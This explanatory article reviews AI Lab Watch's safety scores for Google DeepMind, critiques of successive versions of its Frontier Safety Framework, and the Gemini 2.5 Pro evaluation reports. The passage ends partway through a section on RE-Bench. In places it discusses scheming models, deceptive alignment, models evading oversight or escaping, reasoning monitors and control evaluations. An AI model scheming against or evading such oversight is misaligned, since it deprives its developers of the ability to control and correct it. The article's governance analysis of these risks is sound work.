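# AI Lab Watch's assessment of Google DeepMind's safety practices

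## What AI Lab Watch was and how it scored Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored AI companies on how well they were preparing for extreme risks from their own technology. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, ran it from April 2024 to September 2025 and relied on public information. In July 2025 he gave Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, an overall score of 21%. DeepMind ranked second of seven companies, behind Anthropic at 27% and ahead of OpenAI at 17%.

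He wrote on the front page of AI Lab Watch that he was worried about future powerful AIs causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose his criteria to fit that concern. Harms that AI products already cause, such as biased or abusive output, have no category of their own.

His work on DeepMind often uses four terms. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Scheming is when a model pretends to be aligned (to share its developers' goals) while working against safety measures to gain power. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, as opposed to releasing it to customers.

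A safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had since published one. METR (2025) looked for several elements in each policy, including capability thresholds (abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protections) and security measures for the model weights. DeepMind's policy is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

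### The site and its two scorecards

Stein-Perlman had graded AI companies before. In October 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for developers of advanced AI, and at its request six leading companies released their safety policies the same day. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist, Stein-Perlman and six colleagues checked the policies against the government's list and concluded that the companies fell short of it.

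AI Lab Watch was Stein-Perlman's own project, which he launched on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organization. He had listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated the companies against that list. He had also sent questions to several companies. In *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he reported that a week after writing to them, he had failed to reach Microsoft and had received one very limited answer, from someone replying in a personal capacity.

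So the scores rested on what companies had made public, and a company could lose points for good work it hadn't disclosed. Stein-Perlman knew this. For example, he agreed with a commenter's impression that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI and Anthropic did, but he had no objective public criterion for measuring this.

The project's purpose was also somewhat unsettled. When a commenter asked what the site was for, Stein-Perlman said the original goal was partly to get public attention, but he had realized weeks earlier that he was not on track for that. He said he had launched it largely to get feedback on whether to continue. He expected a more credible organization to produce a simpler scorecard for the general public, with recognized experts doing the scoring.

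The 2024 categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, alignment research, security and internal governance. In a comment under the launch post, Larks pointed to a news report that only DeepMind had given the British government's AI safety institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman's criteria included letting outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities, but he thought DeepMind deserved little credit because the institute had apparently received only a version with safety training and safety filters in place. Testers given such a version learn how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do if somebody got around them.

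Another commenter, Linch, observed that the site made OpenAI and Anthropic the "least-bad" options in 2024, which put DeepMind behind both. Linch doubted that labs should be ranked on a list of activities. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for their survival, whereas DeepMind is part of a large technology company with many other sources of revenue, and the value of DeepMind employees' stock depends mostly on things other than AI, at least in the short term. On this view, DeepMind has less reason to cut corners, regardless of its published policies. Stein-Perlman's later scorecard has no category for such incentives either.

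That later scorecard went up on May 26, 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced that he had redone the content from scratch. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, designed the new site. The criteria changed, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. DeepMind scored lower than OpenAI in 2024 and higher in 2025, but that alone is not evidence that DeepMind's practices improved or that OpenAI's got worse.

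At the same time, he introduced a second website in the AI Lab Watch newsletter. The site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, examined companies' dangerous-capability evaluations in detail. As far as he knew, hardly anyone else was doing this.

AI Lab Watch was unfunded at launch but had funding by 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $371,000 for it from the investor Jaan Tallinn, with Lightcone as the receiving charity.

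According to a notice on the final version of the site, Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it off to someone else. Neither seems to have happened. The newsletter's last issue, on AI companies' policy advocacy, came out in September 2025, and the *AI Lab Watch* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, had nothing newer nine months later.

### The scores of July 2025

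A saved copy of the scorecard, current as of July 13, 2025, has seven categories. Stein-Perlman divided each category into criteria and weighted both the categories and the criteria by how important they were for safety at the time and how much signal the criteria captured. A low weight can therefore mean that public evidence on a subject is a poor guide, so the 6% weight for planning doesn't necessarily mean that planning hardly matters.

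Three of the categories mostly concern things that companies were already in a position to do:

- Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also covers preparing to check whether models will behave well in high-stakes situations.
- Boosting safety research covers doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models.
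- Risk information sharing covers openness about incidents, risks and capabilities. Stein-Perlman made an exception for some research on making models more capable, which he thought companies should keep private.

The other four concern preparation for more capable models:

- Scheming risk prevention is about models that might subvert safety measures, especially during internal deployment. A company that cannot reliably prevent scheming should get ready to catch some of the schemers, and to use models safely even though they may be scheming.
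- Misuse prevention is about stopping customers from causing a catastrophe through an API, the interface by which outside software uses a model.
- Preparation for extreme security is about protecting weights and code from the most capable attackers in the world by the time AI greatly speeds up research and development.
- Planning is about the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that making them safe turns out to be hard.

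The table gives AI Lab Watch's scores for the top three companies. The last column is DeepMind's score in each category multiplied by the category's weight, in percentage points of the total score.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | DeepMind's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 7.83 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 1.68 |
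| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 7.84 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0.48 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 1.04 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 1.56 |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 21.03 |

Meta followed at 5%, xAI and Microsoft at 3% each, and DeepSeek at 1%.

DeepMind earned 15.67 of its 21.03 points, about three quarters, from risk assessment and safety research, which carry only 41% of the weight. It earned 4.32 points from the four categories about preparation, which carry 51%. Its low total therefore mainly reflects AI Lab Watch's judgment that it had done very little, at least in public, to prepare for models more dangerous than the ones it had.

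DeepMind nevertheless did best against its rivals in these four categories, which gave Anthropic 3.27 points and OpenAI 1.02. It beat Anthropic on scheming (8% to 3%), security (5% to 3%) and planning (26% to 14%). The leads on scheming and security mean little, because both companies had done almost nothing in those categories by Stein-Perlman's standard. The planning lead is clearer, but the category's 6% weight makes it worth less than one point. Anthropic more than made up for all three on risk assessment alone, where it scored about four points more than DeepMind.

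DeepMind led OpenAI by 3.6 points in Stein-Perlman's scoring. Research contributed 2.7 points to that lead, planning 1.6, and scheming and security 1.9 combined. OpenAI offset some of this with higher scores on risk assessment (0.8 points) and information sharing (1.5), which concern how a company tests its models and what it discloses about the risks. DeepMind's weak marks in those two categories have a lot to do with how it reported its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship model at the time.

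The scores changed slightly before the site went dormant. In the last version, Stein-Perlman had cut DeepMind's mark for safety research from 56% to 52% and kept its marks for risk assessment, scheming, misuse and security the same. OpenAI rose from 32% to 34% on risk assessment and from 5% to 9% on misuse, and lost two points on research. If the weights and the marks for information sharing and planning stayed as they were in July, DeepMind's overall score was about 20.5% and OpenAI's was 18.4%. DeepMind would still be ahead, but by about two points instead of 3.6.

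### The dispute over the percentages

One objection to the 21% score is that it is too precise for something so vague. Under the announcement of the new scorecard, a commenter named Anders Lindström called it silly to give a score based on "guesswork" and asked Stein-Perlman to skip the percentages. When other readers disagreed, Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered.

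Stein-Perlman had already conceded much of this. On the site he wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and admitted that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgment calls. In the announcement he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, asked why the website then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and better than any existing substitute, because they conveyed a lot of real information, and he knew of no good way to play them down without losing that value. The commenter habryka, who had worked on the site's design, added that without the numbers visitors would face a huge amount of prose, and that the numbers help people find where companies differ most.

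Lindström's question has no satisfying answer as far as absolute levels go. A total of 21% means that DeepMind earned 21% of the available credit on one person's list, under that person's weights. It does not mean that DeepMind had dealt with a fifth of the risk or was a fifth of the way to being safe. A different list could have produced 10% or 40% from the same facts.

The ranking is more robust than the percentages. If all seven categories count equally, Anthropic gets 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so the order of the top three doesn't depend on the weights Stein-Perlman chose. It depends more on which categories he included. If safety research and planning are removed and the other weights are kept in proportion, OpenAI passes DeepMind, 15.3% to 14.5%. Whether DeepMind or OpenAI deserved second place therefore depends on whether published research and written plans should count, and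 reasonable people could disagree about that. These checks don't detect errors in the scores on individual criteria, and a couple of generous or harsh judgments would be enough to account for a gap of two or three points.

### Two other raters

Four days after the date on the July scorecard, two other organizations each published ratings that placed OpenAI above DeepMind. Perrigo (2025) covered them together in *TIME*.

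The first was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. It asks a panel of experts to grade companies on the US academic scale, where each letter grade corresponds to a number. DeepMind was still ahead of OpenAI in the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published that December. OpenAI overtook DeepMind in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and stayed ahead in the winter edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

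| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| Summer 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| Winter 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| Summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

DeepMind's grade rose by half a point over these editions, while OpenAI's rose by almost a full point. The small dip in 2026 was part of a wider pattern. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

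The panel and Stein-Perlman disagreed in July 2025 partly because they were grading different things. *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025) lists the institute's six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Hardin attributed OpenAI's rise to greater transparency, a published whistleblower policy and its sharing of company information. On Stein-Perlman's scorecard, information sharing carried 8% of the weight, and neither current harms nor governance had a category. Safety research, which contributed most to DeepMind's lead over OpenAI on that scorecard, is not one of the institute's six areas, though some of it may count towards existential safety. The institute also considers a wider range of concerns. In 2026 its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging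 harm, and named DeepMind among the companies that had once banned military uses and then gradually reversed that position.

Where the two raters graded the same thing, they mostly agreed. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C for risk assessment and DeepMind a C-. Stein-Perlman likewise scored OpenAI slightly higher, at 32% to DeepMind's 29%. Both raters also put the top three companies clearly ahead of the rest. They disagreed much more about what belongs in a safety score than about what DeepMind had done.

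The other organization was SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. DeepMind's score had fallen since SaferAI's first round in October 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken it.

SaferAI's score of 20% for DeepMind is close to Stein-Perlman's 21% only by coincidence. SaferAI grades the safety framework, the document in which a company lays out how it will manage risk. A later paper on its method, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets out 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and applies them to twelve companies. The median company scored 18%, and one that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. A method like this gives no credit for published research unless it appears in the framework, which removes DeepMind's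 biggest advantage over OpenAI. The difference between the two assessments is clearest for Meta. SaferAI scored it slightly above DeepMind because of its written policy, while Stein-Perlman gave it 1% for risk assessment and 5% overall.

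## Its reading of the Frontier Safety Framework

Stein-Perlman's objections to DeepMind's safety framework predate his 2025 scorecard and are much more specific. DeepMind published the first version on May 17, 2024, and the next day he posted a critique calling it "weak and unambitious". DeepMind has revised the framework three times since. By April 2026, DeepMind had largely dealt with his complaint about internal use and partly dealt with the one about misalignment. It still hadn't promised outside evaluation or public results, and it had removed the fixed testing schedule, one of the parts he had found reasonable.

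### How the first version worked

The basic unit of the framework is the Critical Capability Level, or CCL. To set one, DeepMind looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had seven CCLs in four areas:

- Autonomy: the model can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
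- Biosecurity: the model can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat (one CCL), or help an expert develop a new one (another).
- Cybersecurity: the model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, or enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.
- Machine learning R&D: the model can greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or can automate the research completely at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

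DeepMind planned to watch for these levels with tests called early warning evaluations. It aimed to run them whenever a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power in a single number. DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

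The tests had to be easier to pass than the CCL was to reach. DeepMind wanted tests that a model would almost certainly pass before it came within one testing interval of the CCL, so that a model that failed one round could not reach the CCL before the next.

If a model passed, DeepMind would write a response plan. DeepMind listed five levels of security for the model weights, from ordinary industry controls to hardware that keeps nearly everyone away from them. It also listed four levels of deployment safeguards, from standard safety training to blocking a capability altogether, and called the latter an open research problem. It did not say which levels applied to which CCL.

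### The critique and DeepMind's replies

In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) thought the risk categories were good and the testing plans reasonable. His main complaint was that DeepMind hadn't committed to any of it. The document often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and even the testing schedule was only an aim. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) had described the framework as exploratory and hoped to implement it fully by early 2025.

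Rohin Shah evidently wrote the main reply in the comments, since Stein-Perlman credits one of its answers to "Rohin" and DeepMind lists Shah among the framework's developers. Shah wrote that DeepMind preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any issues, because the science was at an early stage. He added that the company was already running such tests, for example on Gemini 1.5, without an official commitment.

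Stein-Perlman also objected that the framework didn't link safeguards to test results. He thought DeepMind could have committed to regular testing, but that the rest of the framework wasn't precise enough to commit to. DeepMind did intend to match safeguards to CCLs later, though possibly only after a model had passed the warning tests.

He left out one sentence that counts against his claim that the framework contained no commitments. If a model reached the test thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, DeepMind wrote, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. This is close to a commitment. But DeepMind hadn't said which safeguards were suitable for any CCL, and it could choose more testing over stopping, so an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken its word. His claim was slightly too strong,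 but I would not give DeepMind much more credit than he did.

Stein-Perlman cared most about internal use. The framework didn't make clear whether "deployment" included DeepMind's use of its own models, and he thought a lot of the risk might come from a company using AI to develop more AI. Two weeks earlier, he had sent a senior DeepMind employee advice on such policies, and his first item was to clarify this. Shah answered that deployment meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and pointed out that one level of safeguards included monitoring large-scale internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that the monitoring seemed to be aimed at employees misusing a model, while he was more worried about a model scheming and escaping.

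In a further reply, DeepMind conceded that the safeguards dealt only with misuse. It explained that deliberate misuse had seemed likely to appear before misalignment. Version 1.0 of the framework included misaligned AI as one entry in a list of possible future work.

Another gap turned out to be bad wording. Stein-Perlman had found nothing in the framework about testing models after release, when better tools and prompts can bring out new abilities. Shah said the three-month rule was meant to cover released models too, and Stein-Perlman added a correction to his post.

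On accountability, DeepMind had said only that it was exploring how to involve independent third parties and when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies". It hadn't promised to publish test results, or even to announce that a model had reached a threshold, though Stein-Perlman acknowledged that DeepMind had published results for its recent models. Shah didn't address this criticism in his reply.

Stein-Perlman also thought the thresholds seemed high. He thought six of the seven capabilities would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and about four would be a big deal for existential risk. But he admitted that nobody could judge a threshold too high without knowing what safeguards would be in place before a model reached it. Another commenter, who agreed with the description "weak and unambitious", argued that because these were the "level 1" thresholds, DeepMind might add no substantial safeguards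 until a model reached them. The commenter guessed that existing defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) were already too weak for a model slightly below the biology thresholds.

Stein-Perlman's criticism on security was weaker. He was disappointed that some employees could access the weights alone at every level except the highest, whereas Anthropic had said almost a year earlier that it was introducing two-party control. Shah doubted that Anthropic had meant to rule out all such access, since a company that rents cloud computers has to trust the provider. Stein-Perlman thanked him and said he was "pretty ignorant on this topic".

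### Anthropic, OpenAI and a second reading

Stein-Perlman ended his critique by comparing DeepMind's rivals. He called Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promising, although it lacked tests and safety practices for ASL-4, the level above the one that dealt mainly with misuse. He found OpenAI's Preparedness Framework unpromising because it didn't address internal deployment and, he thought, set its thresholds far too high.

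One commenter thought this was unfair to OpenAI because it had at least written down what it would do about the most dangerous models, while Anthropic had avoided criticism by leaving that part blank. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic's existing ASL-3 rules were reasonable and OpenAI's were not, and that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment. He also gave Anthropic credit for acknowledging the gap. But he agreed that if ASL-4 turned out to be meaningless, Anthropic's policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's.

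The commenter had a good point, because a critic who marks down every inadequate rule but is gentler on missing ones gives companies a reason to write less. However, Stein-Perlman did mark DeepMind down for what it had left out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) was kinder a month later in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*. He too considered the framework incomplete and unambitious, but thought any framework was far better than none. He also noted that it applied to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's policy had what he called a giant hole because its partner Microsoft had a poor safety record.

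### The verdict on version 2

DeepMind published version 2.0 on February 4, 2025. In a short comment, Stein-Perlman welcomed its attention to deceptive alignment, DeepMind's term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. He noted that DeepMind now recommended a security level for each CCL, but thought the levels were low. He also found the framework "not very commitment-y", quoting lines such as DeepMind's statement that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly.

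Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a section on deceptive alignment with two critical capability levels (CCLs). A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. DeepMind's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second when monitoring is no longer enough, and DeepMind did not yet have a safeguard for that level. The framework also described control evaluations, in which testers check whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to get past them.

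The part on deployment was firmer than the rest, as Stein-Perlman conceded it might be. A model that had reached a misuse CCL could go on general release only after a corporate governance body approved a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks were acceptably low. But releases with significant restrictions on users didn't count as general, so a limited preview could go ahead without an approved safety case.

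Other parts of the text support his verdict more strongly than the lines he quoted. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Shah's 2024 explanation had also become somewhat less convincing. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had put the framework into practice for models such as Gemini 2.0. Even after this trial, DeepMind had not committed itself on most points.

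### The 2024 list against versions 3.0 and 3.1

DeepMind published version 3.0 in September 2025, the month Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch, and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 is the latest in a July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's list of versions. Stein-Perlman did not make the comparisons below, which apply his 2024 criticisms to the newer documents.

The number of CCLs stayed at seven until version 3.1, but the subjects changed. Version 3.1 also has Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

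| Risk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (from 2.0, also chemical, radiological and nuclear) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, plus a tracked level |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning R&D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 2 | 2, illustrative only | a tracked level only |
| Total CCLs | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

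The tracked levels partly address the complaint about high thresholds, but there are none for cyberattacks or manipulation. The lower threshold for AI research has also become vaguer. The example in version 1.0 was a threefold speedup in algorithmic progress, and in version 2.0 it was a twofold speedup in AI progress. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so on a literal reading a model reaches this threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

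The clearest improvement is in the rules for internal deployment. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached an AI-research CCL. Version 3.1 (2026) instead applies this rule to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. For the misuse CCLs, DeepMind still requires no extra safeguards for internal deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

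DeepMind weakened the framework's treatment of misalignment in version 3.0, labeling the section "illustrative only" and leaving out the control evaluations. In version 3.1 it strengthened that treatment by turning the first misalignment CCL into a tracked level. DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches this level, including the risk from internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. Version 3.1 also removed the second CCL, for models that monitoring can't contain, without directly replacing it.

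DeepMind weakened its testing schedule. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals. Under version 3.1, the only fixed deadline for assessing a new model is its first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model need a full assessment only if they have become more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for safety. A deadline at release makes sense for misuse by customers, who can't use the model before then, but less sense for internal risks, which can begin earlier. DeepMind says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", and it sets alert thresholds below the CCLs for advance notice.

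Safeguards are now loosely linked to capability levels. Each CCL has a recommended security level, but DeepMind can accept a lower one if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could let standards slip across the industry. DeepMind also says in version 3.1 that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific safeguards, which is very close to what Stein-Perlman objected to in 2024.

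The rules on stopping became weaker in some ways and stricter in others. DeepMind wrote in version 1.0 that it "would" put work on hold, and in version 2.0 that its response plan "may involve" doing so. Later versions have no such sentence. But the requirement for approval before release now applies to external deployments in general, including restricted ones, and DeepMind dropped its statement that adoption might depend on other companies.

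External accountability has changed little. DeepMind may involve external evaluators and governments where it sees fit. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, DeepMind aims to inform the authorities, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that might approve response plans, but the single paragraph on governance in version 3.1 names none. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

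### Policy and practice

In early 2025, Stein-Perlman called all existing policies like the Frontier Safety Framework "super weak" and told readers not to expect them to matter. He later wrote that safety at DeepMind depended less on the safety team having good plans than on leaders agreeing to moderately burdensome measures. He thought the same of Anthropic.

Under version 3.1, DeepMind mainly commits to getting internal approval before releasing a model that has reached a threshold or using it internally in high-risk ways. A close reading of the framework can't show how carefully the reviewers look or whether they ever refuse approval. DeepMind may also do safety work that it hasn't promised, as when it tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities before it had a framework. Evidence of what it does in practice has to come from its reports on particular models.

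## Its reading of the evaluation reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without any safety results. The model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks, came out three weeks later, and its first version had no results on dangerous capabilities. After Google added them, Stein-Perlman examined them in two posts, in May and June 2025. He thought DeepMind had failed to show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't claim that it had them.

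### The late model card

*Google breaks its promises*, a quick response in the newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement never mentioned safety.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed the public commitments that Google had apparently breached. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including dangerous-capability results, for major new models that surpassed the existing frontier. That October, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also require companies to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks.

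Google's first explanation, given by its head of product for Gemini on April 3, was that the release was "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model internally before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

On April 16, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson called it "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before release, and perhaps still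 hadn't.

By May 9, Google had expanded the card to 17 pages and included the missing results. It also wrote in the card that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level (CCL). This bears on Bankston's suspicion because DeepMind had designed its early-warning tests to give such advance assurance, so it could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing the new tests. Google doesn't say in the card whether this happened.

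The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline and name its outside testers. DeepMind replied that it was honoring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But DeepMind told *TIME* that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

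The passages that critics quoted from the White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report, which weakens the charge of lateness. Still, a promise to report on new releases does suggest a report at about the time of release. Google has less of an excuse for its silence about outside testers. It had promised to explain the role of governments, but PauseAI found that Google, in its reports through June, never named the testers or said whether governments had taken part.

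Neither of Stein-Perlman's two posts discusses the delay. They deal with what the card contained once the results were in it.

### Cyberattacks

DeepMind tested the model against two cyber CCLs, one for automated attacks on poorly defended organizations and another, Cyber Uplift Level 1, for help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. For the second, DeepMind used a new benchmark covering skills such as reconnaissance, building tools and staying hidden. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

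These results crossed the alert threshold for that CCL, but Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached the CCL because the model still failed most of the hard challenges. Google thought revisions of the model in the next few months might reach the CCL, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

Stein-Perlman wrote in May that the tests seemed good but didn't support this conclusion. DeepMind hadn't disclosed the alert threshold or said what result would mean that a model had reached the CCL. He also complained that DeepMind didn't compare the results with human performance. That is slightly unfair, since the card describes the hard challenges as being at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional, but it gives no scores from actual professionals, so a reader can't tell whether 4 out of 12 would be a low or high score for one.

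His bigger worry was elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give a model so that a test shows what it can do. The card hardly mentioned it. He had heard that DeepMind allowed at least ten attempts per challenge, which would be reasonable, but readers of the card could not know this. He expected the model would already do much better with better tools and supporting software.

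The card itself contains evidence for this. In a footnote, Google says that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had improved significantly on the same kind of challenge since its original report, partly because of better supporting software. Stein-Perlman's own example was Meta, which had concluded from low scores on a set of cyber tests that its models were far from dangerous. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought that Meta's models weren't dangerous, but that its tests hadn't shown this.

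Stein-Perlman's June post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), was a little kinder to DeepMind than his May post. He wrote that the reported cyber results were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous, though DeepMind still hadn't said what would change its mind. In May he had stressed that DeepMind "doesn't show" that the model was not dangerous. The two statements are compatible, because low scores can suggest safety even if better elicitation might raise them, but they give different impressions of how bad the cyber section was.

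### Biology and chemistry

For biological and chemical weapons, the card gives scores on six multiple-choice tests covering virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols, cloning, genetic sequences, and general knowledge related to these weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on all six.

DeepMind based its conclusion on open-ended questions rather than these scores. Experts judged the answers, and DeepMind found that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with all the key bottleneck steps. The questions ranged from what a non-expert might ask to what only someone with a PhD and years of experience could answer, and they covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics. DeepMind ran no open-ended tests of its own on chemistry, but its outside testers covered the subject. The card's brief description of this testing includes no scores, sample questions or indication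 of how often the model did help with a bottleneck.

Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind believed the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. He suspected that the model already outperformed experts on at least some of the multiple-choice tests.

He was right about that. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published expert scores to DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test. The multiple-choice scores therefore couldn't rule out the danger that the model could help someone build a weapon. They didn't show that it could, either, since this kind of knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. The case for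 ruling out the danger depended entirely on the open-ended testing, about which DeepMind disclosed the least.

Reed and colleagues compared reports from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic using STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. DeepMind's report was the worst of the three. No test in it met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even partially, while the best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. However, DeepMind was the only company to give labeled confidence intervals for the virology test.

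The study is a good check on Stein-Perlman because it used a fixed list of criteria and invited the companies to dispute the findings. But STREAM covers only benchmarks, so it doesn't assess the open-ended testing. The study also measures disclosure, and a company can run a careful test but describe it badly.

DeepMind may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a list of the steps where a model fails could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing examples with the sensitive parts removed, or letting an independent party see everything and vouch for the method. With either approach, DeepMind could still publish human scores that are already in the benchmarks' own papers.

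### AI research and the number of attempts

DeepMind's only test of whether the model could automate or speed up AI research was RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from METR that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. DeepMind left out two of the problems because they require internet access.

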